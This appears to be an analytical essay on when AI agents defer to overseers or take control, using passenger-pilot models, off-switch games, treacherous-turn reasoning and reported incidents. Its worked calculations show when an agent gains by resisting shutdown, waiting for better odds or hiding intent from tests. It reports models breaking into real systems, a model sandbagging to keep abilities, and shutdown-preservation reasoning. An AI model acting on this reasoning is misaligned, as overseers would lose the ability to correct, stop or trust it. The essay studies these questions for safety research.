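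An AI system might be able to test itself more thoroughly. Turner imagines an assistant that is about to wipe its boss's computer because it feels sure she wants this. It first simulates its own reasoning with many made-up bosses, whose wishes it therefore knows. It finds that when it reaches this conclusion, it is usually wrong. It could run the same test before disabling an off switch. Suppose it decides to disable the switch in 50 of 1,000 simulations, and is right in only 5 of those 50. It should then put its chance of being right at about 10%, even if its first estimate was 99%.

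Correcting its errors would help an agent pursue any goal. But an agent that wanted paperclips would check whether its past plans had produced paperclips, not whether people had approved of them. The outside view can also favour boldness, if the agent has a record of being too cautious. It doesn't help an agent whose estimates are already accurate. Turner acknowledges that it is hard to say which situations count as similar, and a first attempt to take over a government may have few good precedents.

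### Paying not to know

Gallow describes a case in which an agent would pay to stay ignorant. Sia, his imagined superintelligence, wants only paperclips and values each one equally. She will soon have a chance to give one away. Yesterday, someone who never makes a mistake predicted whether she would. If the prediction was that she would, she has already received 100 paperclips. Before she chooses, she will learn the prediction unless she pays 90 paperclips not to.

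If she knows the prediction, she will keep her paperclip, because whatever she has already received, giving one away leaves her with one fewer. The predictor will have foreseen this and given her nothing. If she doesn't know the prediction, giving the paperclip away would be strong evidence that she has received 100, so she gives it away.

| What Sia does | Paperclips she ends up with |
|---|---|
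| Pays 90 to stay ignorant, then gives one away | 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 |
| Learns the prediction, then keeps her paperclip | 0 |
| Learns the prediction, but gives one away regardless | 100 − 1 = 99 |

The last plan is the best, but Sia can't rely on herself to carry it out. So she gives up 90 to stay ignorant and ends up with 9.

This result needs several assumptions. One is a very good predictor. If the predictor is right with probability a, whatever Sia does, paying is worthwhile only if

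100a − 91 > 100 × (1 − a)

which means that a has to be above 95.5%. Sia must also be what philosophers call a sophisticated chooser, who works out what her later self will want to do and plans around it. A resolute chooser would pick the best plan at the start and stick to it, so she would refuse to pay the 90 and collect 99. So would an agent that could bind itself in advance.

Finally, Sia has to follow evidential decision theory, which tells her to choose the act she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. Gallow writes that he could make the same points with causal decision theory, which considers only what an act brings about. But in this case a causal decision theorist would gain nothing from ignorance. She would keep her paperclip even if she didn't know the prediction, because giving it away can't change a prediction made yesterday.

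The same reasoning would apply if Sia wanted more money, or more of anything else, instead of paperclips. The case is therefore a narrow but goal-independent exception to the rule that agents seek information. Sia's underlying problem is that she lacks control over her later self. If she could get that control by giving up fewer than 90 paperclips, she should do that instead.

### Information as power

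Someone who expects agents to seek power can reply that gathering information is itself a way of gaining power. Tarsney argues for this from his definition of power as the range of lotteries an agent can choose from. Suppose an agent has to call heads or tails on a hidden coin. Its chance of being right is 50% whichever it calls. If it can look first, it can give itself any chance from 0% to 100%. So an agent that puts off an irreversible choice until it knows more is still seeking power in Tarsney's sense.

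An agent might even take risks to get information. Suppose it must call a fair coin toss, and a correct call is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. It should accept up to a 50% risk of losing outright in exchange for seeing the coin before it calls. Tarsney notes that his argument is idealised, since information is almost never completely free.

The reply is right about power, but it doesn't show that an ignorant agent will seek control. A passenger who reads a flying manual during the flight gains some power while the pilot keeps flying the plane. Whether ignorance favours control depends on whether the agent can learn without taking over. Fisher and Hanemann make a similar distinction for development. If drilling is the only way to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, that strengthens the case for drilling some exploratory wells. But researchers can usually study a project's environmental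 costs without starting it.

The agent that wanted the dam might be able to learn from the operators' records whether it would run the dam better than they do. If so, reading the records first would be worth 0.4 × 120 = 48, compared with 42 for the trial, and the operators would stay in charge while it read. If the operators kept the records secret, the agent would have a reason to break in. Either way, there is a 40% chance it would find that it could do better, and its ignorance would then no longer be a reason to leave the operators in control.

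## Whether deference lasts as the agent improves

The passenger leaves the controls alone because she can't fly, but she could learn. If Boise is again worth 1 to her, Denver 0.6 and a crash 0, she should take over once her chance of landing safely is above 60%. With the same goal, she stays in her seat when that chance is 5% and takes the controls when it is 95%.

Suppose she will make the same trip twice, and nobody would resist her taking the controls. Between the trips she can take flying lessons, which reduce her payoff by 0.1 and raise her chance of landing safely from 5% to 95%. A crash on the first trip would prevent the second.

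| Plan | First trip | Second trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both flights to the pilot | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Leave the first to the pilot, take lessons, fly the second | 0.6 | 0.95 − 0.1 | 1.45 |
| Take the controls at once | 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.85 | 0.09 |

Her best plan is to defer to the pilot now and learn to fly. The lessons are worthwhile as long as their disutility is less than 0.35, the gap between her 95% chance after lessons and the pilot's 60%. If they raised her chance only to 55%, they would be worth nothing, because she would still leave the second flight to the pilot. So she can keep deferring through a long period of improvement, then stop abruptly once her chance exceeds the pilot's.

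Her restraint also depends more on her goal as she improves. Among randomly drawn agents that rank a crash last, the share that would take over is p/2, which rises from 2.5% to 47.5%. The share stays below half only because the example has two cities. With ten cities, each equally likely to be her favourite, a perfect flier would have reason to take over in 90% of cases.

A long future can keep even a good flier in her seat. Suppose a crash would also cost her later flights worth V in total. She should then take over only if

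p > (0.6 + V) / (1 + V)

If V is 7, she needs a 95% chance of landing safely, and if V is 20, she needs about 98%. These thresholds apply only if she risks a crash on each flight she takes over. If a single success gave her control of every later flight, she would be risking the whole series on one attempt, and the threshold would be 60% however many flights remained.

### Steering the pilot

A footnote to *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs?*, a LessWrong post, gives the passenger as a case where a pure consequentialist would not want as much power as possible, regardless of its goals. The example doesn't quite show that, because power over the person who holds the controls may be useful to her even though she has no use for the controls themselves.

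She could offer the pilot a bribe. If he would accept it with probability b and otherwise fly on to Denver, she gains 0.4 × b on average, so a bribe that works half the time is worth up to 0.2 to her. She could also threaten him. Suppose a threat has a 5% chance of causing a crash, and that if it fails without a crash, the police arrest her in Denver, which is worth 0.1. A threat that works half the time is then worth 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.545, so she shouldn't make it. If it works 60% of the time, it is worth 0.635, and she should. She doesn't need to be able to fly to bribe or threaten him. The pilot's skill was her reason to leave the controls alone, but it also makes him more useful to influence.

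She would forgo power altogether only if no method of gaining influence had a chance of success above its break-even probability. This could be true because the pilot is already going almost exactly where she wants, because the crew would punish any attempt, or because a frightened pilot flies badly. The pilot might also be better than she is at choosing a destination, for instance if he knows that a storm has closed Boise's airport. But a polite request takes almost no effort and leaves her no worse off if he refuses, so even a tiny chance of success would justify it. It is much more plausible that she would decline kinds of power that are dangerous or take a lot of effort to gain than that she would decline all influence.

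An assistant that leaves its off switch alone lets its user say no, but it could still exercise indirect control by influencing what the user objects to. Neth notes that Rob, the assistant that books hotels for Alice, might have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. Russell has a similar worry about social media algorithms that maximise engagement.

### When there is nothing left to learn from a person

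An agent that defers because it is unsure of its goal can also lose its reason to defer. In the off-switch game, the robot waits for the person's decision because it can learn something from that decision about what she wants. Once the agent has learned all it can from her, it has no further reason to let her decide. Yudkowsky calls this "the problem of fully updated deference".

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates how this happens. At each step a person orders one of ten actions. The value of each action depends on ten features, and the robot doesn't know how much weight she gives each feature. She tends to order good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot infers her weights from her orders and does what it thinks she would most want. It usually obeys at first, but it obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that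 are best for her. If she gave the best order 70% of the time, for example, it would end up obeying about 70% of the time, and only because it would have chosen those actions anyway. The paper also finds that a robot can gain more in the long run by overruling a person with worse judgement, although it takes longer to learn what she wants.

In this simulation, the person benefits when the robot disobeys her, because the robot learns her true preferences. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about a dispute between Yudkowsky and Russell, describes a case that turns out worse. An AI thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and when a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, it concludes that people don't want blue paperclips.

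If the other two theories are equally likely, guessing between them is worth 0.5 to the AI. Suppose that people, left to pursue their own aims, would produce a result worth 0.6 by the AI's standards. The AI would then rather be shut down than guess. But it could also resist shutdown, study people until it knows which theory is right, and then act. Acting on the right theory is worth 1, minus whatever is lost by learning first. If that loss is 0.1, resisting is worth 0.9. The AI should accept shutdown only if the loss would be more than 0.4. If it foresees that it will be able to learn, it already has a reason to protect itself.

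The post quotes several replies from Russell. He argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal an initial probability of zero. Even then, if the AI settled on a goal that gave people at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably do far better than by their own efforts. While the AI still had something to learn, it would act cautiously and ask permission. Continuing to observe people is also an action it could propose to them. If observing is certain to be harmless, nobody needs to object, and if it might do harm, the original argument for waiting applies again.

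Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops looking for evidence when more is no longer worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks that every rule anyone knows how to write for learning human values would lead to a goal far from those values. An AI would need no correction if its rule were perfect, but it would not let anyone fix a flawed one.

Russell's 99.9% refers to results, but a goal can closely resemble ours and still lead to very bad results. If the value of a future were the product of ten things people care about, an AI that ignored one of them could produce a future worth nothing. His reply also defends how the AI would act if left free more than its willingness to be stopped, since an AI confident in a nearly correct goal would have little reason to obey. The post concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI's model of human goals can be wrong in a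 way that people can't correct.

Formal work on deference over many rounds has made limited progress on whether deference lasts as the agent improves. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) explains that a general solution is hard to find because a decision to ask affects the later state of the world, beliefs and chances of correction. Its model includes learning but assumes that actions don't change the physical state of the world, so it doesn't cover an agent that gains resources or disables safeguards while it learns.

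### A learner with the wrong model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when an AI's model of human preferences contains an error. In its example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and only she knows which. A safe action is worth 1. The AI has a 90% chance of having the correct formula for her reward. Otherwise, the formula has a sign error, and the AI calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. An AI with this error always takes the risky action, whatever the person tells it, because both values are higher than the safe action's 1.

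In 5% of cases the AI is faulty and the risky action is disastrous. These cases alone reduce the expected value by 2.5. Even if everything goes as well as possible in the others, the average is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI sees no benefit in obeying it. If the designers instead build the AI so that it must shut down when told to, the person can average at least 0.9 by ordering the safe action and then shutting down any AI that disobeys.

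The forced shutdown fails if the AI can find a way around the switch, and a more capable AI may have more of them. Rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, since a large reward would make correct AIs shut down too. Carey also considers giving the AI a reward equal to what it would have expected to gain by continuing. The AI then leaves the switch alone if bypassing it would be even slightly worse for it, but bypasses it if doing so brings even a small benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts.

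Better learning doesn't fix this kind of error, because the faulty AI interprets all its evidence through the wrong formula. Milli and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard. Their robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each one fits its model. If many don't, the model is probably missing something the person cares about, and the robot keeps obeying. They recommend giving robots too many possible features of human preference rather than too few, since extra features make a robot more obedient and missing ones make it less so.

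Carey gives an example that would pass their check. A robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one watches a person repeatedly choose the good action, concludes that it predicts her perfectly, and then performs the bad one forever. Carey therefore favours a small, separately verified shutdown mechanism that would work even if the rest of the system were badly wrong. Such a mechanism would make deference last by limiting the agent's options, whatever its goal.

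### Waiting for better odds

An agent that already has a fair chance of taking control may still do better by waiting. Suppose it has 20 years left. Each year is worth 0.6 with the incumbent in charge and 1 with the agent in charge. A failed attempt makes every later year worth 0, and a successful one gives the agent lasting control. An attempt would have a 70% chance of success this year and a 95% chance next year.

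- Never try: 20 × 0.6 = 12
- Try now: 0.7 × 20 = 14
- Wait a year, then try: 0.6 + 0.95 × 19 = 18.65

The agent should defer this year even though trying now is better than deferring forever. Waiting is risky because a rival might act first or people might tighten their security. But even if a lost opportunity never returned, waiting would be better as long as the agent had more than about a 30% chance of still being able to try next year.

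*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls the change that follows such waiting a "treacherous turn". An AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to overcome resistance. Bostrom imagines years in which smarter driverless cars crash less and smarter military robots kill fewer bystanders, until people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. That could be true only while systems are weak, just as a passenger's improving skill doesn't change her behaviour until it passes 60%.

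Bostrom adds that an agent may not try to avoid shutdown if it expects its programmers to replace it with a better system that has a similar goal. Suppose the agent values seizing control itself at 1 and failure at 0. It has a 20% chance of success, while its successor would have a 90% chance and would use that control in a way worth 0.8 to the original agent. Accepting replacement is then worth 0.72, and trying now is worth only 0.2. The agent might even malfunction in a way that reassures its programmers, so that they trust the next system more. But if the successor's goals were so different that its success was worth only 0.1 to the agent, accepting replacement would be worth 0.09, and the agent would rather try now. Changing an AI's goals this much between versions removes this reason to accept shutdown and may give the current version a reason to act early.

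### Restraint as evidence

Good behaviour is weak evidence of lasting deference if an agent that was waiting for better odds would behave just as well. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that an agent is waiting. If a waiting agent never gives itself away, the chance is still 20% after any number of tests. If it has an independent 5% chance of giving itself away in each test, ten clean results lower our estimate to about 13% and a hundred lower it to about 0.15%. A more capable agent would probably be better at recognising tests, so the same clean record would be weaker evidence.

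In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares Bostrom's argument to a defence of belief in God. Some theists answer the problem of evil by saying that suffering that looks pointless to people may serve a purpose beyond their understanding. Bostrom similarly argues that people cannot infer that an AI is benevolent from the fact that it seems so. Danaher is unsure whether any amount of testing would satisfy Bostrom. If none would, Danaher argues, then either Bostrom's position is absurd or there is a further reason to share his worry.

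The difficulty is less severe if an agent that is only waiting for a better chance would act differently in different tests. If a passenger stays seated when she has a 5% chance of landing the plane safely, we learn nothing about what she would do at 95%. We learn much more if she stays seated when she believes that she could fly the plane and that nobody would stop her. Restraint is good evidence of lasting deference only when the agent thinks it will never have a better chance to take control. Accepting shutdown is even weaker evidence if the agent expects a successor with similar goals.

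### When deference could last

Deference could last if the incumbent improves too. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent's chance of taking control is its share of the two sides' combined ability, and that its break-even probability is 60%. If the two sides stay equally capable, the agent's chance stays at 50% and it never tries, however capable both become. If they start equal but the agent's ability doubles each year while the incumbent's grows by half, the agent's chance passes 60% within two years.

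People could use other AIs to improve their defences, but relying on AI can also make them worse at overseeing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy, and preferred models that flattered them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), one participant described checking a system's work at first, then becoming "mindless" once it had done well. Others still checked work that mattered to them, so people do not necessarily stop watching when the stakes are high. These findings concern everyday use and don't measure anyone's ability to stop a takeover, but they suggest that an agent's good behaviour could improve its odds of succeeding at one later.

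The contest may also extend beyond a single agent and its overseers. Carlsmith describes a condition in which people keep their power only because AIs choose not to seek it or because efforts to restrict the AIs' options succeed. He thinks this condition would be much harder to avoid than a single AI strong enough to take over very easily.

Lasting specialisation could also help preserve deference. An excellent pilot travelling as a passenger may leave the flying to the crew to focus on work that only she can do, but this gives her no reason to let them choose the destination. Specialisation also lasts only while the incumbent's work is worth the resources needed to sustain it, which is why Yudkowsky doubts on Arbital that a paperclip maximiser would keep trading with people.

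The incumbent may always know some things the agent doesn't. Suppose Alice's tastes keep changing. Under Agrawal and colleagues' condition, Rob should ask about a hotel worth 10 on average only if the variance of its beliefs is at least 20 times β, the measure of how error-prone Alice is. If β is 5, the variance must be at least 100. Rob might start with a variance of 833, and if its tenth observation left it with only 83, it would stop asking. But if Alice's tastes shifted enough between trips to add a variance of 100 each time, Rob's variance would always be high enough for it to keep asking. Changing tastes protect deference only on questions where Alice's current wishes matter to the agent's goal and it can't learn them more easily in another way.

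Deference is most secure when the two goals are so close that taking over isn't worthwhile. Suppose a passenger values landing in Boise at 1 and landing in Denver at 0.98, and would lose 0.03 to the effort and disruption of taking control. She should stay seated even if she is certain she could land safely in Boise. No improvement in her flying can change that. However, improvement may also reduce the effort and disruption, and once that loss falls below 0.02 she should take control.

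An agent may also discover outcomes it had not considered. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time the best it can do is give helpful answers and earn money, so the AI and the sponsor seem to agree. Then it works out how to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The AI may never have planned to betray anyone, and it may have behaved honestly in every earlier test.

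## What people and AI systems do when they could take control

People often keep control of a decision even when they would earn more by handing it over. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) showed this in *The Lure of Authority* with a card game based on Aghion and Tirole's model, in which giving up a decision can be worthwhile because the other person then works harder.

In each of ten rounds, a principal and a randomly chosen partner had to pick one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and gave each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was worth 40 points to the principal, another was worth 40 to her partner, and the other 33 were worth nothing to either. The principal started in charge of the choice but could hand it over to her partner. Each player could then buy a chance of learning which card was which. A chance of e cost 25e² points, so a 50% chance cost 6.25. Finally, the player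 in charge picked a card, and the other could only recommend one.

Fehr and colleagues ran four versions of the game, which differed in how much each player earned from the other's favourite card. If each player searched as much as served their own interest, the principal would do better to hand over the choice when her partner's favourite card was worth 35 to her, and to keep the choice when that card was worth 20.

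| Partner's favourite is worth to the principal | Principal's favourite is worth to the partner | Better choice in theory | How often principals handed over | Average points if they kept the choice | Average points if they handed it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | Keep | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 20 | 35 | Keep | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 35 | 35 | Hand over | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | Hand over | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

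In the third and fourth versions, principals who kept the choice earned 5.8 and 8.2 points a round less, respectively, than those who delegated it. Part of that gap could reflect differences between the people who delegated and those who didn't, so Fehr and colleagues also asked principals how hard they expected their partners to search. By those expectations, delegating would have been better in 68% of the cases where principals kept control in the third version, and in 92% in the fourth. Practice helped somewhat, but principals still delegated only 56.5% of the time in the second half of a 50-round game with a larger gain from delegating.

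One reason seems to be that people dislike being overruled. When a principal delegates the choice and her partner picks his own favourite card, she gets 35 points whether or not she had found her own favourite. But after this happened, principals who had found their favourite were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had learned nothing. An agent that cared only about its points would have treated the two cases alike.

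The two players were equally good at searching, so this game doesn't test deference to somebody more competent. Another version was closer to the passenger's situation, because the principal learned nothing after delegating and so had no opinion for her partner to overrule. Principals delegated more often in that version than in one where delegating was more profitable but their partners could overrule them. People may therefore find it easier to leave a decision to an expert when they have no view of their own.

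### What control is worth for its own sake

A principal might also keep control because she dislikes risk. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) presents a way to separate this motive from valuing control for its own sake. A principal first states the least effort she would require from her partner before letting him decide. At that level of effort, she should be indifferent between deciding and delegating, each of which amounts to a lottery over sums of money. Later she states how much money each lottery is worth to her when no one has a decision to make.

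Suppose a subject is indifferent between deciding for herself and delegating. When control is not involved, she values the lottery from deciding at 50 points and the one from delegating at 58. Deciding for herself must have been worth the other 8 points to her. Her attitude to risk can't explain the gap, because it already affects both values. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of their subjects valued the right to decide for more than what it helped them gain.

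Someone could still describe these people as maximising outcomes if the feeling of being in charge counts as part of the outcome. They would then resemble the agents in Gallow's "grand world" decisions, who can care about an act as well as its results. But they are not outcome-maximising agents in Tarsney's sense, and their behaviour is a poor guide to what such agents would do. For example, a passenger with a strong enough taste for control might want the pilot's seat even if she knew she couldn't fly. Language models might pick up a similar taste from the human writing they learn from, or developers might train them to dislike being in control.

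### Acting on a convenient belief

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents where its Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. Each model was told to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

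People had therefore given the models their goal, and Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing any other, coordinating with each other or trying to hide what they did. Access to other machines was a means to the task, much as Omohundro's chess robot gathers resources to play chess. No expert was available to complete the exercise for the models. But the outside organisations were already running their own systems and knew far more about them than the models did, so leaving those systems alone would have been a form of deference.

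Claude Mythos 5 behaved the worst. It released harmful software that outside machines installed, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions.

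Anthropic also paused recordings of the incident and asked the model questions. At one point the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called this estimate a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% without any new evidence.

The change can affect whether the next step is worthwhile. Suppose the step would gain the model G if the target were simulated and lose it H if the target were real. If the chance that the target is real is 5%, the step is worthwhile as long as H is less than 19 times G. At 1%, the limit rises to 99 times G. An outcome-maximising agent would estimate the chance before deciding what to do, but Mythos 5 seems to have come closer to deciding first and then adjusting its estimate. When it admitted that it might be doing harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and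 stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%.

The model may have known that its targets were real. In July, Anthropic reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer would stay private (27% of the time, compared with 13%). Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words also found signs of "this is real" in 19% of the actions where its written reasoning called the environment simulated. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

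### What made the models stop

Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents after changing what the models had seen. These replays are more informative than the incidents alone because they show which changes led to restraint.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the target was real | It noted that the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45% |
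| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet | It always gave up its original plan, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the limits of the exercise | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder had just arrived, and 40% if it had arrived three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | It engaged with the target in about 67% of replays instead of 69% |
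| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target forbidding access | It engaged with the target in about 23% of replays, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A note to the model forbidding access | It never engaged with the target |

Opus 4.7 knew that it had reached a real company but assumed that it had permission. A prohibition changed its behaviour much more than further evidence that the company was real, which made almost no difference. This looks more like obedience than a comparison of outcomes. But a notice forbidding access also suggests that the target isn't part of the exercise and that the hidden information is probably somewhere else, so an agent that cared only about finding the information would also have a reason to leave. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to tell a model that the information was on the forbidden machine and see whether it still stayed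 out.

A third model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, did stop by itself when it recognised a real company's name. Replays weaken this as evidence of restraint. Starting from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If it kept repeating the same reasoning, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

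The same model behaved very differently when it was allowed to quit. Its original target had shut down partway through the exercise. In replays where the instructions let it quit without penalty if the task had become impossible, it quit within four turns every time. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to quit an exercise it could no longer complete, but the command for quitting didn't work, and it then broke into an outside system.

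This fits the break-even calculation, since the option to quit gave the model a better alternative. It also fits a model that has learned to follow instructions and treats permission to quit as one. Either way, the option to quit was a safeguard that was easy to add and that the original exercise lacked.

### The effect of training and of the goal supplied

Comparing models in the same situation gives some idea of how much restraint depends on training. Anthropic built simulated exercises that a model could not complete within the rules. Across 150 runs per model, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that at least part of its environment was fake, so these rates may be a poor guide to how often it would do harm when the consequences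 were real. An automated examiner was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

Another simulation copied parts of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the eight Claude models that Anthropic had released carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in settings that encouraged cheating on tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. All the models had the same opportunity, and the exercise was simple enough to test willingness more than skill, so the difference came from training. The result doesn't show whether training changed what the model valued, changed how it reasoned, or weakened a habit of staying within the rules.

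Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly on tests to avoid losing abilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. This is close to what Bostrom predicted, since abilities are useful for most goals. But Apollo Research also found that the goals in a model's instructions significantly influenced how deceptively it behaved, so the result is better evidence about what a model does when given a strong goal than about which goals it has otherwise. The result also concerns a model protecting its own abilities, and doesn't show whether the model would leave a decision to someone better able to make it.

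### Restraint for the sake of future models

A goal that nobody supplied seems to have influenced another model. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe reasoning they noticed in transcripts of standard tests. Developers often train a model to repeat behaviour that did well in training. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might make similar behaviour more likely later, and it considered this when deciding how to act. The tests mentioned neither training nor future models, and Højmark and Newman had not tried to produce such reasoning.

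*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, a post by N8 Programs (2026), quotes a model as calling resistance to shutdown a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced". The usual argument is that wanting to preserve its goals gives an agent a reason to resist people. This model seems to have accepted shutdown because it wanted to preserve goals, and thought the ones worth preserving were those its developers intended.

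This restraint looks more like calculation than anything in the Claude incidents, since the model was weighing how its behaviour would affect later models. But it did not depend on anyone else being more competent. It also depended on the content of the model's goal, so it is not an exception that holds for all goals. Højmark and Newman point out that a model that wanted something its developers would reject could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, keep its goal, and act on it later. Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of habits the model developed during training, when it had reason to think about how developers would test and reward it, though they also discuss other explanations.

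A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. The effect can go in either direction. Mythos 5 seems to have been more willing to do harm when it thought its surroundings were fake, whereas a model that thinks its developers are watching may behave better than it otherwise would.

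### An experiment that varies skill and shared goals separately

None of these results directly tests the theory of when an outcome-maximising agent would decline control, because current language models may not be outcome-maximising agents. A model that leaves somebody else in charge may just be obeying, and one that takes over may have misjudged its chances. A better test would measure what an agent prefers, give it a chance to take control, and vary the incumbent's skill and aims independently.

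For example, an AI agent could decide whether to let another program steer a simulated delivery. If the agent takes over, it has probability p of reaching its own destination, which is worth 1 to it. If it lets the other program steer, the delivery has probability q of reaching a destination worth only d to the agent. Failure is worth 0 in both cases. As in the passenger's case, the agent should take over only if p is greater than q × d.

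| Other program's chance of success (q) | Value of its destination to the agent (d) | Break-even probability | What an agent with p = 0.5 should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | Defer |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | Take over |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | Take over |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | Take over |

The two middle rows are the most useful. In one row, the other program is skilled but has a quite different goal, and in the second it has nearly the same goal but usually fails. An outcome-maximising agent should switch from deferring to taking over at the same value of p in both rows. An agent that defers in one row and takes over in the other at the same p is responding to skill or agreement for its own sake. An agent that defers in all four rows, even when p is 0.95, is probably following a rule.

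Researchers would first need to know how much the agent values each destination, since telling a model to value something at 0.3 doesn't guarantee that it will. They could borrow Bartling and colleagues' idea and offer the same lotteries with no control involved. Suppose that, when a computer draws the result, the agent prefers a chance of reaching its own destination to the other program's delivery whenever that chance is above 27%. If it then refuses to take over until its chance is above 45%, the gap of 18 percentage points measures its reluctance to take control. If it takes over at 15%, it values control itself, as many people do. If its choices between plain lotteries are inconsistent, it is not an expected-utility maximiser, and its behaviour in the main test is little evidence for or against the theory.

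The agent would also have to know the odds, so researchers should show it both track records and ask for its estimates before it chooses. They should repeat the test with many unrelated goals, because an exception that doesn't depend on the goal should appear with nearly all of them. They should also vary permission separately, since it had such a large effect on Opus 4.7. The instructions would explicitly allow the agent to take over in some runs and not mention taking over in others.

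A simulated delivery shares a weakness with Anthropic's exercises, since an agent that thinks nothing is at stake may behave differently than it would if the stakes were real. It would help to give the test small real consequences. For example, the "destinations" could be two charities, with the agent's success deciding which one receives a donation, in a setting where the agent could do no wider harm.

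Running the same test on a model before and after training it to defer would help show whether it declines control because it calculates that the odds are too poor or because of the training. If its choices between plain lotteries stayed the same but it now needed much better odds before taking over, the training would have added a reluctance to take control without changing how it valued the outcomes. Raising p over a series of rounds would then show whether that reluctance lasted once the model was clearly the better pilot.
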